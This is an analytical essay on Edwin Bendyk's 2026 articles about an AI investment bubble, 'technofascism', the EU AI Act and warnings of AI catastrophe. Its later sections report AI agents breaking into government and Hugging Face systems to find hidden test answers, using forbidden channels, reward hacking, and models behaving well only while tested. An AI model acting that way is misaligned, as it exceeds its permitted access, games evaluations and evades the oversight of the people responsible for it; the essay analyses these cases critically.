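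Chip sales measure what AI companies spend. Capacity would grow rapidly if demand were enormous, but it would also do so in the last year of a bubble. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Several went bankrupt, and the fibre later carried the traffic of a much larger internet. AI chips would lose their value faster than fibre because they become outdated within a few years. Comparing revenue from customers with the cost of the chips and loans would be a better test for a bubble than looking at share prices or capacity. The evidence so far supports Bendyk's worry about financing but does not point to a global crisis.

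### What technofascism means, and where Palantir comes in

Bendyk reports that the word "technofascism" is already in use. He does not define it or name a source for it in the opening, so readers have to take its meaning from the wider debate.

The word is older than generative AI. The historian Janis Mimura used "techno-fascism" for the rule of planners and engineers in wartime Japan. By March 2025, *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (Blog of the APA, 2025) had applied it to the large American technology companies and their spending on data centres. The Belgian philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh (2026) argued in *Technofascism*, a journal article from January, that digital technologies have brought mechanisms of control, forms of organisation and ideological patterns that strikingly resemble historical fascism.

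In Poland the word became prominent in April 2026 because of Palantir, an American company that supplies data analysis and surveillance software to armies, police forces and immigration authorities. Palantir is one of three keywords on Bendyk's article, although he does not discuss it in the opening. On 18 April the company published a 22-point political manifesto summarising a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. OKO.press' *Manifest technofaszyzmu?* (2026) discussed the manifesto for Polish readers. Karp and Zamiska argue that free societies need hard power, which in this century will be built on software. They say that someone will build AI weapons in any case, so what matters is who does. They also say that America should replace its volunteer army with universal service, and that some cultures produce breakthroughs while others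 remain dysfunctional and regressive.

Some critics objected to the manifesto's militarism and its ranking of cultures, while others objected to Palantir being the one to issue it. Coeckelbergh, quoted by OKO.press, observed that Palantir is neither a party nor any other body that answers to the public. He warned of open repression and warmongering, but also of a subtler change in which surveillance becomes normal, officials leave their judgements to opaque systems, and power concentrates in the few companies that build them. Majmurek (2026), in *Manifest Palantira*, summed up the programme as complete surveillance of society with no democratic control over the technology oligarchs.

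We can use these last two to form a working definition of technofascism as a system in which a few companies own the software a state needs to watch, judge and fight, and voters can no longer control either the companies or the state's use of their products. This fits Bendyk's phrase about a political system that grows out of AI, though he may have meant something broader.

SpaceX also fits part of the definition. Krytyka Polityczna's *Muskizm* (2026), an extract from a book on Musk, notes that the Pentagon and NASA both depend on the company. The book compares Musk with Henry Ford, whom Bendyk used as an example in 2024. Ford's system promised workers a share of the gains, whereas Musk sells governments and individuals the idea of self-sufficiency while making them dependent on his infrastructure.

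Two events of 2026 count against the strong version of the claim. On 12 June, the day SpaceX went public, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July ("The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", Lawfare, October 2026). A government that can do this to a leading AI company has not lost control of the industry. *Kto trzyma hamulec?* ("Who is holding the brake?"), in the Polish newsletter historicalimaginationlab, asked whether this was a responsible use of an emergency brake or a show of force by a state that had discovered it could ration access to intelligence. Four members of Congress from both parties demanded to see the legal basis. In November, investors sold AI shares partly because they feared the effects of an election, which they would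 have had little reason to fear if voters no longer mattered.

Neither event is very reassuring about democracy. An executive branch that can switch off a company's product without explaining its legal grounds could also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The danger may then come more from an alliance between a government and the companies it favours than from companies that have escaped government control. "Fascism" suits such an alliance somewhat better than it suits plain corporate power, but it still implies suppression of opposition that had not happened in the United States by the end of 2026. In *Suwerenność cyfrowa jako fundament bezpieczeństwa państwa* (2026), Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, uses the milder word "technodominance". His claim, which is easier to defend, is that global companies control digital infrastructure, technical standards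 and the main channels of communication.

### Two questions folded into one

The choice between a crash and technofascism combines an investment question, whether earnings will justify today's prices, with a question of law and ownership, whether a few companies will hold power that voters cannot check. Either can go well or badly regardless of the other.

A crash could concentrate power further. When weaker companies fail, those with large reserves can buy their data centres cheaply and hire their engineers. Amazon lost over 90 per cent of its market value after 1999 but survived and came to dominate online retail and cloud computing. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the industry's present course takes power from the public whether or not the technology works well.

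AI can also develop while the shares of AI companies fall. On 9 November, four days after the Nasdaq's worst day of the autumn, Anthropic released the results in which its newest model scored above 40 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A bust would make it harder to pay for the next generation of models, but the existing ones would remain.

The choice leaves out the possibility that AI keeps improving while public institutions keep control of it, which seems to be what the title, "How to tame AI?", refers to. Bendyk defended that possibility in 2024, when he argued, like Acemoglu and Johnson, that institutions decide how a society uses a technology. Given the title, he probably has not abandoned it, but the opening contains no proposals.

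### The AI Act and Europe's dependence

A search found no article by Bendyk about the EU AI Act or Europe's dependence on American technology companies. The Act is nevertheless the main attempt to regulate AI in Poland. It came into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. It bans the unacceptable uses, which include social scoring, systems that manipulate people, and emotion recognition at work and in schools, according to UODO's *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji*. High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, need risk management, documentation and human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and assess the most powerful ones for serious dangers.

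The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Parliament and the member states backed those dates. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU also provides for lighter duties where other product law already protects people equally well.

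Poland needed its own law to set up supervision, and the president had signed it by mid-September 2026. The law creates a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. The Sejm, the lower house, appoints the commission's chair for five years with the Senate's consent. At a public hearing on 15 September, the candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, promised to prioritise regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. She said the first inspections would cover systems that assess employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). Civic organisations asked her how independent the new regulator would be.

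This has little bearing on Bendyk's two outcomes. The Act regulates what people may do with AI, but not who owns the companies or how they finance data centres. Several of its bans would hinder a surveillance state, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Palantir does much of its business in those areas.

The Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications opposes regulation beyond the EU framework. In its comments on the draft Polish law, *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), the chamber called that framework sufficient and added that some experts find it excessive and a threat to innovation. The argument is strongest for small companies, which have to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over few customers, though lighter rules would not give them their own chips or models.

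Michał Kobosko, a Polish member of the European Parliament, starts from that shortage in *A European recipe for tech sovereignty* (2025), where he calls Europe a "digital colony" that imports four fifths of its digital technology. He supports the EuroStack initiative, a plan to build European alternatives from basic infrastructure upwards. The Commerce Department's order strengthened his case by showing that the US government can cut off access to a model overnight. But a European data centre filled with American chips would still depend on American export policy, and the chip supply is as concentrated as it was when Bendyk spoke about it in 2021.

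A possible bubble also complicates the plan. If prices are too high, a government that builds now overpays for equipment that will be outdated within a few years, and taxpayers share the losses. If it waits for a crash, it may buy the same capacity for much less, but until then its hospitals, offices and army keep relying on companies whose services another government can cut off.

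## The September 2026 article on warnings of an AI catastrophe

Bendyk (2026) turned from money to the dangers of AI in *Sztuczna apokalipsa* ("Artificial apocalypse"), published on 29 September, again as *Polityka*'s cover story. According to its introduction, reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control and breaking into other computer systems come almost daily, and the Pope, eminent researchers, politicians and even the heads of technology companies are appealing for action before it is too late. The online headline asks whether AI will kill us and sweep away the old order, and answers that it will certainly make a mess.

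The headline's question is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The printed article has only the two-word title, so the question and its answer may come from the website's editors. As in June, only subscribers can read most of the text. In the free opening, Bendyk neither says that AI could end humanity nor rules it out.

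Bendyk makes one general claim of his own in the article, that AI agents become more dangerous as they become more intelligent. His subheading puns on *agentura*, his word for the agents, which normally means a network of spies. He only reports the appeals and the experts' reassurance that nothing serious has happened so far. He doesn't question anyone's motives. The word "even" before his mention of the company heads suggests surprise that they have joined in, which would make their appeal more credible.

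### The incidents he lists

Bendyk writes that OpenAI's agents attacked the websites of the US Education and Commerce Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government and the University of New Mexico's library.

"Attacked" is too strong for two of these. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its models had read public information on two SEC sites and data from the Census Bureau, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The company found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to SEC data, according to Huamani and Burke's Associated Press report, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Bendyk also says the agents posted what they found on an open forum, which the Associated Press report does not mention.

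The US Education Department did face a crude hacking attempt, which failed. Bendyk says it was aimed at data from the civil rights division, but according to the research lab Transluce, those data were already public. Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failed attempt on Canada's national archive. On 17 June, AI agents sent the American site more than 200,000 requests. They were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and bullying from a published AI test, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Bendyk confidently attributes the attempt to OpenAI, but Transluce does not attribute it with confidence.

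The Australian case, to which Bendyk gives half a sentence, was more serious. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an agent had reached both public and non-public data through the health department's website, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published the day before Bendyk's article, OpenAI admitted that its models accessed government sites without authorisation in June and apologised for its response. The experts' reassurance therefore fits the American government sites better than the Australian ones. In New Mexico, an agent tried to access a restricted record, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026).

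Reports came almost daily in late September, but most of the incidents they described dated from May and June, and OpenAI was still going through its records for more. Publicity also depended on who investigated. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The number of reports could rise because companies look harder, or fall because they publish less, even if the agents' behavior doesn't change.

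### How an agent gets out of hand

Bendyk's opening omits the most severe case, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In July two of the company's most capable models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* recounts. They were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is the right word if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

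Training may explain such behaviour. If developers score an agent only on whether its answer is right, it gets nothing for giving up at a blocked page and a point for finding a way round. Over thousands of rounds, training strengthens the habit of getting round obstacles, although nobody asked for it. The score doesn't help the agent tell a broken link from a deliberate barrier, because both stand between it and the answer.

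This supports Bendyk's claim that more intelligent agents are more dangerous, because a capable agent can get past a barrier that stops a weaker one with the same habit. But the danger also depends on what the developers reward and which systems the agent can reach, and the developers can change both without making the agent less intelligent.

### Stronger reasoning and control over development

A photo caption in the article goes further than the opening text, stating that the better AI can reason, the greater the risk that a system will take control of its own development. The opening gives no argument for this claim, and Bendyk may not have written the caption, since editors often do. The claim does resemble Harari's idea of self-shaping AI, which Bendyk discussed in 2024.

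The case for it starts from the fact that building an AI model requires reasoning. Engineers choose experiments, write code, select training material and judge the results. A model that reasons better can do more of this work. At first people check every step, but as the work gets faster and harder to follow, checking takes more effort, and competing companies are tempted to do less of it. Eventually people may still approve each new model after an older model has made most of the choices that shape it. Control would pass gradually, without any AI agent escaping.

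Better reasoning alone isn't enough for this to happen, because a model could write all of its successor's code and still follow human instructions faithfully. The danger arises if it also pursues its own aims and people fail to notice. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence for that, since the agents were working on the test they had been given.

### Who was appealing, and for what

The opening does not identify the appeals, but by late September there were several of each kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development and stronger safeguards. Czarnecka's *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?", 2026), published in *Polityka* a week before Bendyk's article, noted that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic, accusing the industry of playing with people's lives. Senior people at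 AI companies agreed with him, and one Anthropic employee put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, according to wPolityce.pl's *Scenariusz jak z Terminatora* (2026).

Politicians, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, had joined researchers in signing the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in May 2025 that AI was one reason he had chosen his name, after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers in the industrial revolution. The Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* had already said in January 2025 that AI's possible threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention.

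Bendyk's list is accurate, but the people on it want different things. The statement's signatories want a ban until their conditions are met, while Amodei asked for slower work and stronger safeguards. A reader who agrees that someone must "do something" could support either position.

### Whether people are still in control

Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist and mathematician, answered with a flat no when Czarnecka asked whether AI would kill us all. He says the predictions come from incompetent people who have not worked on the subject for long. He also says that people control AI and decide how to use it, and that models are too big to copy themselves between computers like viruses.

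His complaint about competence doesn't apply to everyone who is worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has also issued warnings. Part of the question also lies outside computer science. When a reader asked why anyone should listen to a non-engineer on AI, Szułdrzyński (2026) replied in *Nie zostawiajmy przyszłości AI tylko inżynierom i big techom* ("Let's not leave the future of AI only to engineers and big tech") that the technology now raises political, moral and philosophical questions as well.

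Sankowski's point about size holds for home computers. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and no ordinary laptop could run it. But one data centre can send a terabyte to another in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The copy would still need expensive hardware at the other end, so it would be easier to find than a virus. However, an agent can do harm without copying itself, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

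That case also tests his claim about control. Marcin Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, is not an alarmist, but he describes the case much as alarmists do. In naTemat.pl's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?"), he says that the agents found unforeseen gaps, communicated through forbidden channels and went beyond the purpose of the test. Monitoring systems then detected them and the security team stepped in. Asked whether people could have shut the agents down at any time, he says that ultimately they could, but the reaction was not always immediate.

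In July, people had enough control to stop the agents, but not enough to keep them within their limits. Sankowski's reply to the extinction warning depends only on the first kind of control, and he is right that it still exists. Coxon does not dispute this. As Czarnecka pointed out, he says that today's models are not intelligent enough to outwit people to the point of extinction. His warning is about what companies may build if no international body can control the pace. *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital plague"; Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz, 2026), published in a right-wing weekly, similarly names a technology race without enough safeguards as the greatest threat, so Polish commentators do not divide neatly into left and right on this subject.

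Sankowski's other answers in the interview are less reassuring than his first. He says that people can already use AI models quite effectively to attack computer systems, and can persuade some models to ignore their safeguards. He and Bendyk could easily agree that AI will cause trouble.

### When the people who warn have something to sell

Marciniak's main objection is that warnings tend to appear just before a company releases a new model. He says a sceptic should ask whether this is a coincidence or clever marketing.

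A coincidence is quite likely, because companies release models often. If four companies each launched one every two months, there would be a launch about every 15 days on average. If the launches were evenly spaced, a warning on almost any date would fall within a week of one. To show that the timing is deliberate, Marciniak would have to compare the timing of the warnings with that of the companies' other statements.

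Even a deliberate warning could be true. A commercial interest makes the warning weaker evidence, because the company might have issued it whether or not the danger was real. If the company would have issued it in either case, the warning isn't evidence for or against the danger, and we need other evidence.

Warnings have also come from people with no AI model to sell. Former US officials warned in August that AI agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). On 12 October a panel of medical experts for *The Lancet* compared AI with nuclear war as a threat that could wipe out humanity (Rzeczpospolita, 2026, *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość*). The panel's expertise is in health rather than machine learning, so its warning is better evidence that concern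 has spread than that the forecast is right.

The incidents are stronger evidence than anyone's opinion. Marketing may explain how some executives talk about the future, but it does not explain these admissions. An apology to a foreign government is bad publicity, and a company that wanted attention from the German wiki would not have left the story to Reuters.

Others worry more about the problems the warnings push aside than about who profits from them. The Italian commentator Daniele Ciacci, quoted in PCH24.pl's *„Wszyscy zginiemy”?* (2026) ("'We are all going to die'?"), complains that talk of extinction by 2030 draws attention away from biased algorithms, access to personal data, the use of artists' work for training, and the water and energy that data centres consume. This is a fair criticism of some headlines, but it mostly does not apply to Bendyk's opening, because unauthorised access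 to government websites is a present harm.

### From losing control to extinction

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, takes the fear of extinction much further than Bendyk. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Growiec (2025) starts from the claim that nobody truly understands what happens inside modern AI or can control it. Its abilities, meanwhile, keep improving as companies use more computing power and data. No law of physics prevents a machine from surpassing the human brain. Since nobody knows how to guarantee that such a machine would act for humanity's good, he expects people to lose control of it and thinks this could well end humanity.

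The conclusion depends on three steps. Someone has to build AI that surpasses people, people have to lose control of it, and the loss has to be fatal. The overall probability is the product of the three, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step has happened. With made-up numbers, the same for each step, the result varies enormously:

| Probability of each step | Probability of extinction |
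|---|---|
| 80% | 51% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 0.8% |

A person who gives every step a 50 per cent chance should therefore worry a great deal, while one who finds each step unlikely can reasonably put the risk below 1 per cent. AI's progress since Growiec wrote has made the first step more likely. The summer's incidents are evidence about the second step, but only for weaker systems that people could still stop.

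The best reply to Growiec is that people can control things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, because they could test what it did. His side answers that a capable model, unlike aspirin, may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

The third step has the least evidence. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no one able to switch the system off, so a powerful enough AI would come into conflict with people even if it bore them no malice. The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of an AI seeking resources, since the agents took what they needed for a test. Orliński (2026), in *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata* ("AI, or scenarios for the end of the world"), turns to the novelist Stanisław Lem for the means an AI might use. According to a caption in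 the article, networks now control air traffic, trains, factories and the safety of nuclear power plants. An attack on these could kill many people, but killing everyone would be far harder, and no incident in 2026 came close to either.

### What came out after publication

On 6 October OpenAI apologised again, this time to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). But by August, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed unauthorised online actions by new models during tests, as Szułdrzyński noted. Huamani and Burke report that several competing labs made similar disclosures after the Hugging Face break-in.

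This strengthens Bendyk's case, because the agents he named all came from one company, and their behaviour might have reflected that company's carelessness. The behaviour was also more widespread than his list suggests. The day after his article came out, Cable and colleagues reported that agents had also probed websites of the White House, the Departments of War and Justice and several state agencies, often using them in unintended ways and sometimes breaking explicit rules. They had so far found no case in their data of agents reaching anything non-public, which supports the experts Bendyk cites on the United States. In Australia, where an agent did reach non-public data, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site by the time of the hearing, according to Bot Mutiny.

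In New Mexico, the attorney general and a state lawmaker went beyond appeals and proposed AI safety measures after the university incident, Searchlight New Mexico reported on 2 October. This supports Bendyk's report that politicians want action. It has little bearing on the risk of extinction, since a state has reason enough to want rules when an agent tries to access a university's restricted records.
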